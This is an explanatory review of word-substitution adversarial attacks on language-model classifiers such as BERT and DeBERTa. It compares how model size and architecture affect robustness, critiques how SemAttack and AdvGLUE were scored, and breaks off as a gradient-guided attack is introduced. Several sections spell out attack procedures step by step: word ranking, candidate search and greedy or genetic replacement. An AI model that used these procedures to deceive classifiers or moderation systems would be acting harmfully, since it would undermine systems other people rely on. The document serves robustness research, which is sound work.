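# Model size, architecture and resistance to word-substitution attacks in pretrained language models

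## Word-substitution attacks, how they are scored, and the models compared

A word-substitution attack automatically searches for word replacements that change a language model's output for a text while aiming to preserve the text's meaning. Researchers run these attacks against classifiers, which are models that label texts, for instance by marking a film review as positive or negative. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. The researchers had trained BERT, a language model from Google, to predict the star ratings of reviews. It correctly predicted the lowest rating for a review containing the complaint "They need to hire experienced sales rep". Replacing "experienced" with "skilled" changed the prediction to the highest rating.

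Most people would read the two versions as the same complaint. Whether a larger model, or one with a newer design, would have kept the right rating depends heavily on how the attack searches for substitutions and how researchers count its results. Larger pretrained models generally do better on ordinary test items, so it is reasonable to hope that they would also do better here.

### TextFooler, step by step

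Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and later studies commonly use the attack as a reference point. The attacker only needs to send texts to the model and read the label and confidence score it returns.

The program starts by ranking the words. It deletes each one in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of a word w is

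I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the model's score for Y. If the deletion alone pushes the model to another label, the formula also adds the rise in that label's score. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

The program then looks for candidate replacements, starting with the most important word. It takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of related meaning close together. Each neighbour must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. Ordinary word vectors put some opposites close together, so Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pick out synonyms.

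The attack filters the candidates in two ways. It keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word, to preserve the grammar. It also puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Candidates that score below a set similarity are removed. In a film review that called animated faces "very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the similarity filter was on and with "diction" when it was off.

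The last step is greedy replacement. If any surviving candidate flips the model's answer, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word in the ranking. It never goes back to a word it has already replaced. If it runs out of ranked words before the answer flips, the attack fails on that text.

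In the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These changes flipped the classification by an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words and queried the model 1,134 times per review on average.

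Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. On a set of shorter film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 11.5% under the full attack and 68.3% when the program picked the words to replace at random. The sentence filter weakens the attack, but less than one might expect. Without it, accuracy on the same reviews fell to 6.2%.

Jin and colleagues also attacked two older networks without BERT's pretraining, whose accuracy on IMDB fell to 0.0% and 0.3%. BERT's 13.6% is still poor, but the improvement gave some reason to hope that the next generation of models would do better again.

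### Other ways to find the replacement

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the greedy loop and changed the source of the candidates. Their attack, BERT-Attack, uses one copy of BERT to propose replacements and targets a second copy trained as a classifier. The first copy can propose words because BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words. To rank the words in a sentence, the attack masks each one instead of deleting it. To find candidates, it gives BERT the sentence with nothing masked and takes the most probable words at each position. The original word stays visible because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The proposals suit the whole sentence, while neighbours from a fixed table of vectors may not.

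A word that fits the context can still mean the opposite, so for sentiment tasks the program uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. It does not use TextFooler's part-of-speech check. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for these words the program tries combinations of replacement pieces and keeps the ones that BERT rates as most natural.

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, describe one run of BERT-Attack from start to finish. An LSTM classifier had flagged a sentence as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. The attack tried 26 versions, then changed the opening word of "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given", and the classifier switched to "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. The new answer is only just over the line, which is typical of a search that stops at the first flip. (Whether "Given" keeps the sense of "Despite"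 is a fair question, and doubts of that kind have a literature of their own.)

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, a hand-built English dictionary that groups words into sets of synonyms. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also lets the attack replace the name of a person or place with another name of the same type, choosing the one that occurs most often in texts of the other classes.

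PWWS also settles the replacements before it settles their order. For every word it finds the synonym that most reduces the model's probability for the correct label; call that reduction ΔP. It then measures the word's saliency, the fall in the same probability when an "unknown word" marker stands in its place. The order of replacement follows the product

H = softmax(saliency) × ΔP,

where softmax rescales the saliencies of all the words so that they are positive and sum to one. A word thus comes early if the model leans on it and a damaging synonym exists. TextFooler's ranking uses only the first of these facts. On the other hand, TextFooler tests each candidate in the text as already altered, while PWWS picks every synonym by its effect on the untouched original. Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on convolutional and LSTM networks, and not on BERT.

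Genetic search does not replace words in a fixed order. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, start from 60 copies of the text, each with one word changed. The program picks the word at random, favouring words with many synonyms. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted word vectors, keeps the four that fit best according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the attacked model's score for the wrong label. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents and then undergoes one more change. The search runs for at most 20 generations.

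Genetic search recombines whole sets of changes, so it can find pairs of replacements that work only together, which a greedy search can miss. It succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, compared with 52% when the researchers applied the same word-changing step greedily. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) also builds its attack on a genetic algorithm.

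It is expensive, however. The table gives figures that Li, Ma and colleagues published for three attacks on BERT classifiers trained on IMDB.

| Attack | Reviews still classified correctly | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |

The accuracy in the last row is based on only 50 reviews, so its standard error is about seven percentage points, compared with about one point for the other rows, which use 1,000 reviews. Gaps between models of different sizes are often small enough for these errors to matter.

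The software library in *TextAttack* (2020) splits every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a rule for swapping words and a search method, so researchers can change one part and hold the rest fixed. A name such as "TextFooler" or "genetic search" in a results table refers to a combination of these settings, and two studies that use the same name may have set different constraints.

### How researchers keep score

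Clean accuracy is the share of test items the model gets right before any attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test items it still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked items that the attack causes the model to get wrong, and researchers usually count only items the model got right before the attack.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 test items before an attack and 27 after it. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its accuracy under attack is 27%. The attack overturned 63 of the 90 correct answers, so its success rate is 63/90, or 70%.

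Suppose a weaker model gets 80 right before the attack and 24 after it. The success rate is again 70% (56/80), yet accuracy under attack is three points lower. The attack was equally effective against both models, but the first had higher accuracy before it. Larger models often do too, so a gain in accuracy under attack may reflect better ordinary performance rather than added resistance. A study of size should therefore report both the success rate and accuracy under attack.

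Studies calculate attack success rates over different sets of texts. Alzantot and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking only texts that the model had classified correctly. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, defines the rate over all texts that the attack attempts, but its reported figure fits a count over correctly classified texts. In its test, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%, with a reported success rate of 79.6%. The attack therefore overturned 75.4 of every 94.5 correct answers, or about 80%. Dividing by all texts would give only about 75%. In the SemAttack study, Wang and colleagues count every altered text with a wrong label as a success, including texts the model had already misclassified. This would give 73% instead of 70% in the worked example. The gap widens as clean accuracy falls, and their BERT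 classifier for Yelp's five star-rating classes was only 70.6% accurate before the attack.

The perturbation rate is the share of words an attack changes, so four replacements in a 40-word text give a rate of 10%. The query budget is the number of times the attacker may query the model for one text. Without limits on both, a program that keeps trying substitutions can defeat almost any classifier, sometimes by replacing most of the text.

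The 2021 benchmark therefore fixed its limits in advance. It allowed at most 50 synonyms per word and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. The attack could change up to 30% of the words in short news items and 10% in the much longer film reviews. The query budget was 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 queries for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review. Genetic search performed poorly within that budget, so the benchmark used only greedy attacks. Its charts show accuracy under attack falling as the limits on synonyms and changed words loosen, so figures from different studies are comparable only if these settings match.

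The average number of queries an attack needs can also measure resistance, since an attacker has to work harder against a model that takes more queries to defeat. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) report it along with accuracy under attack and attack success rate. They also attack entire test sets, whereas many earlier studies used a sample.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access means that the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients. The gradients measure how a small change to the input would change the output. SemAttack, in its basic form, is a white-box attack. It uses gradients to find a small shift in the word vectors that would change the model's answer, then picks the permitted replacement words whose vectors are closest to the shifted ones.

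An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and genetic search all work under this condition, but they need confidence scores, and some services return only a label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the label. The attack first swaps random synonyms into up to 30% of the positions until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, and refines the result with a population-based search.

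Attacks also differ in which model the program searches against. In a direct attack, the program searches for altered texts using the scores or gradients of the model being tested. In a transfer attack, it finds the altered texts using one model, and the researcher then tests a different model on them, unchanged.

Attacking a model directly is usually far more damaging than reusing texts altered to fool another model. Jin and colleagues gave BERT altered IMDB reviews that had defeated other networks, and it correctly classified 90.2% of those that had defeated a convolutional network and 87.9% of those that had defeated an LSTM. Transfer worked better on SNLI, where the model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. There BERT correctly classified 67.7% and 59.3% of the texts made against two older networks. Altered texts that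 barely cross one model's decision boundary may well fall on the correct side of another's.

A good score on transferred texts is weak evidence that a model would resist a direct attack. Transfer tests do have an advantage for comparing model sizes, because every model receives the same texts. A direct attack creates different texts for each model, so a difference in scores may partly reflect how well the search happened to go.

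An attacker can also combine the approaches. For their black-box tests, Wang and colleagues trained a substitute model to imitate the target's outputs, attacked the substitute with full access, and then used the resulting texts to attack the target.

### The models

BERT and the later models that studies of size and design compare (RoBERTa, ALBERT, T5, DeBERTa, OPT, Llama and Gemma) are all Transformers. A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates the representation of every word by drawing on the other words, in proportions called attention weights. Developers first train the network on large amounts of unlabelled text. Model size usually means the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

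BERT is an encoder, which means that it represents each word using the words before and after it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in books and Wikipedia articles and trained the network to recover them. They released a base version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters and a large version with 24 layers and 340 million parameters. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but changes the training and uses far more text. ALBERT reuses parameters from layer to layer, so its parameter count understates how much computing it does.

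T5 has both an encoder and a decoder, and it treats every task as turning one text into another. The decoder is a network that produces text from left to right. The largest version of T5 has 11 billion parameters. OPT and Llama, both from Meta, and Google's Gemma have only a decoder. These models process each word using only the context to its left, which suits them to writing text.

DeBERTa is the family at the centre of the 2022 claim. In BERT, a single vector for each word mixes what the word is with where it stands. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, gave each word two vectors, H for content and P for relative position, and called the result disentangled attention. The attention score between words i and j then has four parts:

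A(i,j) = H_i·H_j + H_i·P_j|i + P_i|j·H_j + P_i|j·P_j|i.

The first part compares the two words' contents. The second and third relate the content of one word to the relative position of the other, so that "deep" and "learning" can have a stronger link side by side than in separate sentences. He and colleagues dropped the fourth, which adds little when positions are relative. They also feed in each word's absolute position just before the network predicts the hidden words, whereas BERT adds it at the start. The new parts brought modest gains on ordinary tasks. Removing any one of them from a base-sized model lowered its score on a reading-comprehension test by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The design changes how the model uses word order, but a word-substitution attack changes the words and keeps their order, so there is no obvious reason why the design should help against it.

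| Model | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 110 million |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 124 million |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | encoder | 184 million |
| BERT-large | encoder | 340 million |
| DeBERTa-Large | encoder | roughly 400 million |
| DeBERTa-XLarge-v2 | encoder | 900 million |
| DeBERTa-XXLarge-v2 | encoder | 1.5 billion |
| Llama3-8B | decoder | 8 billion |
| T5, largest version | encoder and decoder | 11 billion |

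The figure for DeBERTa-Large is an estimate based on He and colleagues' remark that a model with 1.3 billion parameters is three times its size. The figures for the two v2 models come from Microsoft's model cards. The *DeBERTa* card for XXLarge-v2 lists 48 layers, and the card for XLarge-v2 lists 24.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning is the older way to make a pretrained model perform a task such as labelling film reviews. Devlin and colleagues place a special marker at the start of every text and take the vector C that BERT computes for it in the last layer. A small classification head, a table of weights W with one row per label, turns C into probabilities through softmax(CWᵀ). With two labels and BERT-base's vectors of 768 numbers, the head adds 1,536 weights to the model's 110 million. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the parameters, old and new. The fine-tuned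 classifier does one task and returns a probability for every label, which TextFooler and similar attacks use to guide their word substitutions.

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user writes an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?", adds the text, and reads the label from the model's reply. People commonly use large decoder-only models this way, although developers can also add a classification head to them. An attacker targeting a prompted model may receive only words, without scores, and the result can depend on how the user phrased the instruction.

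Fine-tuned and prompted models are hard to compare on equal terms, because a study that compares a fine-tuned BERT with a prompted Llama changes the size, architecture and manner of use all at once. Wang and Lin left prompted models out of their main benchmark because Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, two generative models that are small by present standards, had lower clean accuracy on its tasks than fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, despite having many times the parameters.

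### Size and architecture in the 2022 claim

In the SemAttack study, Wang and colleagues concluded that adding parameters and expanding the architecture "have little effect on defense against adversarial attacks". They based this on texts made to attack BERT, which had similar success rates against DeBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-XXLarge-v2.

The sentence contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The claim about size is that a model with more parameters and the same design would be about as easy to defeat. The claim about architecture is that a model of the same size with a newer design would be too.

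Comparing the two DeBERTa models cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. When He and colleagues scaled the model up to 1.5 billion parameters, they also adopted a new vocabulary of 128,000 word pieces, roughly doubled the training text from 78 to 160 gigabytes, added a convolution layer and made the position and content calculations share weights. If the two models are equally resistant, perhaps none of these changes affects resistance, or perhaps one increased it and another reduced it.

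A cleaner test of size uses a size series, a set of models from one family that differ mainly in their number of parameters. The natural way to test architecture is to compare families at a similar size, such as the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. But these families also differ in their training text, so a difference in resistance could come from either the text or the architecture.

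## Attacks made against BERT and tried on larger models

The 2022 claim about size and architecture rests on a transfer test. Wang and colleagues report no attack that searched against DeBERTa itself, so the claim depends heavily on which of the texts made to attack a BERT-base classifier they tried on DeBERTa, and on whether those texts kept their meaning.

### How SemAttack alters a text

SemAttack can take its replacement words from three sources, separately or together. One is typos. Like the earlier attack TextBugger, SemAttack swaps, drops or replaces letters, so "good" can become "gopd", "6ood" or "god". Another is WordNet, used only for synonyms. Wang and colleagues left out WordNet's broader and narrower terms because these led to replacements such as "rank" for "fifth".

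The remaining source is BERT's own representation of words in context. Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 common words and ran them through BERT, which gave about 2.2 million vectors. To find candidates for a word in a new text, the program computes the word's vector in its sentence, looks up the 700 nearest stored vectors and keeps the words that occur among them more than eight times. The candidates depend on context, so "ordered" gets "ate" and "tasted" in a review of a lunch, and "drink" in a review of a bar. They are related words but often not synonyms. The neighbours of "bird" include "parrot", and those of "keyboard" (the instrument) include "violin".

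Together the three sources offer about 12 candidates per word. SemAttack searches over all the words at once. It adds a shift e* to the text's word vectors and adjusts that shift to minimise

L(e*) = ‖e*‖ + c × g(x′),

where x′ is the altered text. The first term keeps the shift small. The second measures how far the classifier still prefers the correct label y to the best wrong one:

g(x′) = max[ f_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x′), −κ ],

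where f_i is the classifier's raw score for label i. The constant c sets the weight of a wrong answer against the size of the shift, and κ is the margin by which the wrong label should win. On the inference dataset SNLI, Wang and colleagues set κ to 0, so a bare flip was enough. The program improves the shift and swaps in the nearest candidates for up to 100 rounds. The original word is among the candidates, so most words stay as they were.

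Using all three sources, SemAttack made BERT mislabel 97.6% of Yelp reviews while changing 4.3% of the words. On SNLI, it altered only the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair, and succeeded on 92.6% of items while changing 15.6% of the words.

### The DeBERTa comparison

For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-XXLarge-v2 on SNLI and tested both on texts that SemAttack, TextFooler and BERT-Attack had altered to fool BERT. The table gives success rates in percent, counting any wrong label as a success. The BERT column gives results for direct attacks, which were white-box for SemAttack and black-box for the other two.

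| Attack | BERT (direct) | DeBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-XXLarge-v2 | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 73.2 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 63.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 65.6 |
| SemAttack, typos | 21.2 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 53.8 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 63.2 |
| SemAttack, BERT neighbours | 90.2 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 66.7 |
| SemAttack, all three | 92.6 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 64.3 |
| Mean | 70.0 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 65.7 |

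The larger DeBERTa did no better than the smaller one. The attacks had a slightly higher average success rate against it, and it did worse on four of the six. Wang and colleagues also counted how often a text produced a wrong label they had chosen in advance. By that measure, the larger model did worse on five attacks and tied on the sixth. The differences are small and have no error margins, so it seems safest to treat the two models as about equally vulnerable to these texts.

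The two models were also nearly equal on unaltered SNLI items, with 92.8% and 93.1% accuracy. Since the extra parameters barely improved accuracy on the ordinary task, SNLI is a poor test of whether size helps.

The FreeLB column is for a model with adversarial training. FreeLB adds small harmful shifts to the word vectors during training, and the model learns to answer correctly despite them. The mean success rate against this model was about 18 points lower than against DeBERTa-Large, which Wang and colleagues describe as a slight improvement. They do not name the pretrained model they used, but it was probably RoBERTa, because the SemAttack study follows the choice of models and defences in *Adversarial GLUE*, where Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had used FreeLB on RoBERTa a year earlier. If so, the FreeLB and DeBERTa columns differ in the underlying model as well as the training. The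 18 points cannot all be attributed to the defence, because the study did not test an ordinary RoBERTa classifier for comparison.

### Which texts DeBERTa received

The figures in the typo row are hard to reconcile with the published definition of success rate. Typos fooled BERT on 21.2% of items, yet the success rate on DeBERTa-Large was 88.1%. By definition, the rate covers one altered text for every item attacked, including the texts that failed to fool BERT. If Wang and colleagues gave DeBERTa-Large the whole batch, and it misjudged every text that fooled BERT, it would also have had to misjudge about 85% of the texts BERT got right to reach 88.1%. That is very unlikely for a model with 92.8% clean accuracy.

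More plausibly, Wang and colleagues replayed only texts that had already fooled BERT. They do not mention this selection in the paper or in the instructions published with their code, although the attack script accepts a separate model for testing.

Even this explanation does not fully fit the word-change rates. The attack using BERT neighbours changed 15.3% of the words in the direct test and 27.6% in the DeBERTa test. If about 80% of the first batch's successful texts had averaged 27.6%, the average over all of them could not have been as low as 15.3%. Wang and colleagues either selected the texts further, generated new ones with other settings, or measured the rate differently.

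A smaller problem is that one result doesn't fit the counting rule, which is supposed to include texts that the model had already misclassified. The study reports a 16.3% success rate for HotFlip, an older attack, against an LSTM that misclassified 29.5% of Yelp reviews before any attack. These figures are consistent only if the count left out at least some of the earlier errors.

If DeBERTa did receive only texts that had fooled BERT, the 88.1% would be the share of BERT's typo failures that DeBERTa-Large shared. An attacker who started with 100 SNLI items and could test attacks only on BERT would end up with about 19 typo texts that fooled both models (21.2% × 88.1%), compared with about 77 texts using all three sources. Typos would then be the weakest version of SemAttack against DeBERTa, although they have the highest success rate in the table.

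The comparison between the two DeBERTa models is still valid despite this, provided both received the same texts. It would show that attacks that succeed against BERT also succeed about as often against the larger model as against the smaller one. However, misspellings have the highest rates, and they don't test a model's knowledge of synonyms.

It is also unclear whether DeBERTa's answers were really wrong. SNLI hypotheses average seven words, so changing 15% of the words means changing about one. That word may settle the answer, whereas a 135-word Yelp review with one altered word still contains plenty of other evidence of what the customer thought. Suppose the first sentence is "A bird is sitting on a fence" and the hypothesis is "A bird is outdoors". If "bird" becomes "parrot" in the hypothesis, the hypothesis no longer follows, and a model that correctly changes its answer is marked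 wrong.

Wang and colleagues checked their altered texts with human readers only for Yelp and a set of Chinese news headlines. The readers saw 50 original and 50 altered texts from each and chose between the correct label and one wrong label. Their accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.9% on Yelp and from 94.0% to 93.7% on the headlines. These results are reassuring for long reviews but provide little evidence about seven-word hypotheses, where even the meaning of "neutral" depends on small differences in wording.

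### Adversarial GLUE and its stricter selection

The 2021 benchmark Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is also a transfer test, but people checked its automatically altered texts. It contains attacked versions of five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and three tasks about whether one sentence follows from another or answers a question. About half of its 4,978 test items come from word-level attacks. These include TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger's typos, SememePSO, which finds replacements in a dictionary that breaks words down into units of meaning, and CompAttack, which mixes several kinds of change. The rest have rearranged sentences, distracting additions or difficult wording that people wrote by hand.

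To make the word-level items, Wang and colleagues attacked three surrogate models, which stood in for the eventual targets: a BERT classifier, a RoBERTa classifier and an ensemble of RoBERTa classifiers. They kept an altered text only if all three misclassified it and at most 15% of its words had changed. Five paid annotators then labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to choose the original label.

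On MNLI, an inference dataset like SNLI but with more varied sources, TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 61.5% of items on average, but only 1.6% of items produced a text that passed every filter. Most of the losses came from automatic filters, which removed texts that failed to transfer or had too many words changed. Annotators also rejected about 71% of the word-level MNLI texts that reached them. No annotators checked the SNLI texts in the DeBERTa comparison.

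The next table gives percentage scores for six fine-tuned models. The last five columns cover the word-level items, averaged over tasks. ELECTRA is an encoder pretrained to tell original words from machine-made replacements.

| Model | Clean GLUE | AdvGLUE | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | SememePSO | Typos | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 45.9 | 32.0 | 33.9 |
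| ELECTRA-Large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 49.8 | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| T5-Large | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 67.9 | 58.5 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 67.6 | 59.5 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 62.5 |

Every model scored much lower on AdvGLUE than on clean data, with drops ranging from 32 points for DeBERTa-Large to 52 for BERT-Large. Clean scores did not reliably predict scores under attack. ELECTRA had the best clean score but the second-worst AdvGLUE score, even though it was pretrained to detect replaced words. DeBERTa had the best overall AdvGLUE score, but ALBERT beat it on all three attacks that replace words without introducing typos.

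Each family appears at only one size, so the table cannot show the effect of adding parameters. It does give some evidence about architecture, because BERT-Large and DeBERTa-Large are close in size but 27 points apart. That gap is hard to reconcile with the SemAttack study's conclusion about architecture, which the same two lead authors drew a year later from a comparison within the DeBERTa family. However, some of the gap may come from DeBERTa's training text, and some from how the benchmark's items were selected.

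### Why surrogates make some models look worse

Suppose models A and B are equally easy to fool. Each fails on 30 of the same 100 altered texts, including 12 that fool both. A researcher who uses A as the surrogate will keep the 30 texts that fooled A. A then scores 0%, while B gets 18 of the 30 right and scores 60%. If the researcher had used B as the surrogate, the scores would be reversed.

AdvGLUE uses items selected because surrogate BERT and RoBERTa models got them wrong. The copies tested on it were trained separately, so they did not score zero, but they had a lot in common with the surrogates. BERT-Large did worse than random guessing on every task, scoring 33% on film reviews, where guessing would get 50%. A model scores that far below chance only when the items were chosen because similar models get them wrong.

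Wang and colleagues acknowledged the concern but replied that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, still scored below RoBERTa, which was. They took this to mean that the texts expose weaknesses shared across architectures. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on two of the five tasks. ELECTRA matched RoBERTa on film reviews and beat it on duplicate questions and question answering. Its average was low because it scored 15% to 20% on MNLI and 23% on RTE, a smaller inference task. The selection could also have lowered RoBERTa's score without bringing it below ELECTRA's.

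The items that were not filtered using the surrogates give better evidence that the ranking is partly real. On hand-designed questions about numbers and quantities, BERT-Large scored 23%, RoBERTa-Large 28% and DeBERTa-Large 52%. On questions about negation and the order of events, they scored 16%, 38% and 45%. The choice of surrogates therefore does not explain all of DeBERTa's advantage over BERT. However, these items involve no word substitution, so they cannot show how much of the advantage on the word-level attacks is real.

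DeBERTa-Large was wrong on 25% to 37% of AdvGLUE's word-level items, compared with 80% to 88% of the altered SNLI texts. The AdvGLUE items should have been harder, because they had to fool three surrogate models. The datasets differ, so the comparison is not clean, but the most obvious reason for the gap is that AdvGLUE's annotators threw out texts whose correct answer had changed or become unclear.

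FreeLB did less well here too. RoBERTa-Large scored 50.5% with it and 50.2% without it, and FreeLB lowered the score on four of the five word-level attacks. If the FreeLB model in the SemAttack study was a RoBERTa, its better results there may be due as much to RoBERTa as to the defence.

### Later scores

Neither study included a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters, and developers have since built far larger ones. Newer AdvGLUE scores exist, but they are hard to compare with the 2021 table. The test set is private, so developers have to submit their models through the official AdvGLUE site for scoring. Researchers who don't submit have only the public development set of 738 items, of which 78 are question pairs.

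Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, an automatically compiled list of published results, has entries from February 2026 for two open models with extra training. The best version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7% and the best version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3%. If these figures are comparable with those from 2021, the Qwen model beat DeBERTa-Large by about 16 points, while the Llama model scored about 11 points below it despite having about 20 times as many parameters. The two newer models are almost the same size, so parameter count cannot explain the 26-point gap between their scores. The list does not show whether the gap comes from the base models or from the details of training and prompting.

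Wizwand's *Natural Language Understanding on AdvGLUE (Adversarial Evaluation)* has a top score of 68.3%, from May 2026. Four entries from April appear to pair accuracy on clean and attacked texts, with gaps of 10 to 24 points, compared with 32 to 52 points in 2021. Without the models' names, these entries are only weak evidence of progress, but models clearly still have trouble with the attacked texts.

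Recent work makes more use of a successor dataset, AdvGLUE++. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used it to test versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. They also compressed some of the models by replacing each large n × m weight matrix with two thinner matrices that have r(n + m) weights in total, where r is much smaller than n or m.

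Compression generally made the models more robust, which counts against the idea that a model needs more parameters to resist attacks. But Asante and colleagues measured robustness by the drop in accuracy between clean and attacked items. A compressed model that does worse on clean items has less accuracy to lose, and a model that guessed at random would show no drop. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from lower clean accuracy.

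Researchers also still use small encoders to find texts for testing large models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions and examines how reliably language models judge such answers. It attacked ModernBERT, a recent encoder, on 1,416 items. TextFooler changed the model's prediction on 15.6% of them, and an attack that introduces typos did so on 25%. ModernBERT was only about 65% accurate before the attack, so it was not a demanding target. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o was also hurt more by typos than by synonyms, the same order that the SemAttack study had found on DeBERTa.

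### Fixed texts and an attacker who adapts

Transfer tests are a good way to find weaknesses that models share. If BERT-base and a DeBERTa model with 14 times as many parameters both misclassify an altered text, and people agree that its correct label has not changed, the extra parameters did not remove that weakness. An attacker could exploit it without access to the larger model.

Some shared weaknesses may come from the data more than from the models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested encoders and eight large language models on inputs with all the nouns removed or the words shuffled. Fine-tuned encoders kept much of their accuracy on inference tasks, and the large language models followed the same pattern, except for one that reasoned before answering. They attribute this to shortcuts in the datasets, meaning superficial clues that give away the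 answer. Two models that learned the same clue from SNLI could both fail when an attack alters it, whatever their sizes.

A low transfer rate is much harder to interpret. On Yelp, Wang and colleagues tested an LSTM on texts made against BERT, and at most 36.0% of them fooled it. They concluded that the LSTM was more robust than BERT. But when SemAttack searched against the LSTM directly, it succeeded on 88.1% of reviews. It had to change more words than it did against BERT (19.2% instead of 4.3%), but the transfer rate alone would still badly overstate the LSTM's resistance.

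BERT-Large kept 27% to 29% accuracy on AdvGLUE's fixed MNLI items, even though the items were selected partly by using BERT. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to learn which words to change. When the program attacked a BERT classifier directly, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.9% on one part of MNLI and 0.8% on the other. The attack used about 15 queries per item and changed roughly 3% of the text.

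The transfer results give a minimum success rate for a direct attack on DeBERTa, because an attacker with direct access could first replay the texts that worked on BERT and then search for new ones where those failed. Two models with the same minimum may still differ a good deal under direct attack. The larger DeBERTa might take more queries or more changed words to fool, or it might be just as easy to fool. Measuring the difference requires a separate search against each model.

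## Direct attacks on fine-tuned models of different sizes and designs

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a separate search against each model. The models were T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, OPT from 125 million to 13 billion, and Llama at 7 and 13 billion. The largest OPT model is about 100 times the size of the smallest, whereas the larger DeBERTa model in the SemAttack comparison was about four times the size of the smaller one.

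The tests used five datasets. IMDB and SST-2 are labelled by sentiment. IMDB's film reviews average 279 words, while SST-2's single sentences average 20. MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news stories, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. AGNews contains news items on four topics, and DBpedia contains knowledge base entries in 14 categories.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to each layer. They also stored the parameters at reduced precision to save memory. For the main tests, they gave each model the text with an instruction such as "Choose the sentiment of this review?" and trained it to produce the label as a word, without a classification head.

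### A gradient-guided attack

The attack is white-box. It starts by calculating the gradient v of the loss L, which measures how far the model is from the correct answer, with respect to the text's vector e:

v = ∇ₑL.

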